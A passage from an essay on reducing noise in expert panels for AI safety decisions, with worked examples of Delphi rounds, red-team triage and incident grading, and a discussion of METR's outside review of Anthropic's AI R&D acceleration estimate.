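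Without the test, this member would have said 25%. Moving from 25% to 80% multiplies the odds by 12, from 1/3 to 4. The member therefore thinks the result is 12 times as likely from a model that meets the threshold as from one that doesn't.

**Median.** The median is 25%, so the company adds no safeguards, and the test has no influence.

**Delphi round with reasons.** The facilitator circulates the estimates and an anonymous description of the test. If the other members take the result at face value, they each multiply their odds by 12, and the median rises to 80%. If they have doubts and multiply by only 3, the median rises to 50%. If someone points out that the tools had contained the solution, the fifth member goes back to 25% and the median stays where it was, now because the panel has found a flaw in the test.

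**Discussion led by a senior sceptic.** The most senior member, whose estimate is 10%, opens the meeting by calling the official report reassuring. The others move their estimates halfway towards 10%, and the fifth member decides not to mention an unofficial test. The median falls to 17.5%.

| Procedure | Final estimates (%) | Median | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of private estimates | 10, 20, 25, 30, 80 | 25% | No |
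| Delphi, others accept the test | 57, 75, 80, 84, 80 | 80% | Yes |
| Delphi, others have doubts | 25, 43, 50, 56, 80 | 50% | Yes |
| Delphi, test proves flawed | 10, 20, 25, 30, 25 | 25% | No |
| Discussion, nobody mentions the test | 10, 15, 17.5, 20, 45 | 17.5% | No |

The discussion could also have ended near 80% if the fifth member had spoken up and convinced the others. If the chance of that is 40%, two identical panels would reach opposite decisions 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because one person spoke up in one panel and not in the other. The Delphi round has a similar weakness if the facilitator leaves the test out of the summary.

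A chair can reduce this risk by asking every member, before anyone gives a verdict, what evidence they have that the others may lack. The sceptic should speak last. Once the panel knows about the test, the best next step is probably to repeat it with another member watching, since the decision depends on whether the result is sound.

The fifth member may not be free to share the details, for instance because they would help someone build a weapon. That member could still tell the panel that the result should multiply their odds by about 12, but the others would have to take the figure on trust. Letting one other member see the test and give a separate opinion would be safer.

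### Triage, incidents and releases

No experiment has established the best procedure for each kind of AI panel. The following arrangement is based on one reasonable reading of the evidence from other fields.

| | Red-team triage | Urgent incident | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | One reviewer, with a second for some findings | Three on call | Five to seven |
| **Procedure** | Separate scores on a written scale | Separate grades, then a short discussion | Separate assessments, private estimates, discussion, second private estimates |
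| **Time** | Minutes per finding | Under half an hour | One to three weeks |
| **Who sees the evidence** | The reviewers and the triage lead | The response team | All members, with especially dangerous details limited to two or three |
| **Final say** | Triage lead | Incident lead, with a later review by other people | A named executive |

Reviewer time matters most in triage. If a company receives 200 findings a month and each takes 20 minutes to score, scoring them all takes 67 hours with one reviewer per finding and 133 hours with two. The company could instead send a second reviewer only the quarter of findings closest to the threshold for action, plus a random tenth of the rest. This adds 65 reviews, for a total of 88 hours. The random tenth gives the company a continuous noise audit and helps it catch reviewers who score findings far from the threshold to avoid a second opinion.

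A common objection to written rules is that consistent errors are worse than varied ones. Suppose ten reports describe the same kind of jailbreak, and there is a 20% chance that the company's rule underrates it. If it does, reviewers who follow the rule will underrate all ten. If reviewers instead use their own judgment, and each has a separate 20% chance of underrating a report, the average number of underrated reports is two under either method. But reviewers using their own judgment will almost certainly grade at least one report correctly, which could alert the company to the danger.

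Varied errors help when cases repeat and someone compares the grades, but they are poor protection when one mistake is enough to cause the harm. If each of ten release decisions has a 20% chance of error, independent errors would produce at least one wrong verdict 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a single shared error. In triage, a company can keep grades consistent and still have a chance of spotting a bad rule if reviewers follow the scale but flag any grade that seems wrong to them.

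For an urgent incident, the three on-call staff should each write down a grade before they talk, which takes a minute or two. If pausing the system does little harm and is easy to reverse, the highest grade can trigger the pause. Suppose each person has an independent 10% chance of missing a serious incident and a 10% chance of overrating a minor one. Using the highest grade would miss 0.1% of serious incidents but cause a false alarm in 27% of minor ones. Using the majority's grade would make each mistake 2.8% of the time. The company could pause on the highest grade and use the majority's grade to decide how long to stay paused. In practice the three would share some errors, so both rules would miss more serious incidents than these figures suggest.

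Release panels are rare enough to justify the full procedure. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) describe Delphi as relatively simple and cheap, and regard traditional meetings as inefficient, so a structured procedure need not cost much more than the meeting it replaces. Adding many members is harder to justify, because going beyond five judges removes little noise when their errors are correlated, and each extra member could leak dangerous details.

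Members who know the rule can game it. If the policy used the mean instead of the median, the five estimates in the worked example would give 33% and trigger the safeguards. Members at 10% and 20% who wanted a quick release could bring the mean down to 27% by both answering 0%, but this would not change the median. The median also wouldn't reflect how far an honest dissenter was from the rest, so the company should require reasons for every estimate and show the decision-maker all the estimates and reasons.

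A procedure can also weaken individual responsibility. Graefe and Armstrong note that decision-makers can share responsibility when a group agrees and is satisfied with its work. This is comfortable for them, but it may leave nobody to answer for a bad release. One executive should therefore sign the decision, attach the members' separate estimates, and explain in writing any departure from the panel's advice.

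### METR's second review of Anthropic

A company can also have outsiders judge the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this later in 2026 for part of the *Risk Report* that Anthropic published that August. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

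According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

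In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra, who reports this, judged from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

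This was a very close case. In a separate assessment of the company in October, METR estimated the acceleration at about 2, but its staff were not unanimous and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Two careful teams could easily disagree about whether the acceleration was above or below 2. We can't tell from one pair of verdicts whether the difference was noise, especially since METR knew Anthropic's answer before it gave its own.

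METR's main contribution was to show that the public wording sounded firmer than the private estimate. A second reviewer can also find faults in an argument whose conclusion it accepts, and comparing only the verdicts would miss them. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

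This kind of review takes a lot of staff time. According to Bot Mutiny, the October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic also tried a much quicker check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The check took 24 minutes, and the response began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest.

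Outsiders can check only part of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Readers are in the same position as panel members who are told that a secret test should multiply their odds by 12.

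Greater access can lead to more redactions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, perhaps because the reviewers had seen less that was worth hiding.

METR was at least open about the limits on its work, which is unusual. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 AI evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, on a scale from 0 to 2, for how fully they described the evaluators' circumstances. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

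METR could publish each staff member's separate estimate of the acceleration, which would show more about the noise in its judgments without revealing Anthropic's secrets. Anthropic could also show the redacted evidence to a second outside team, which would record its own estimate before reading METR's.
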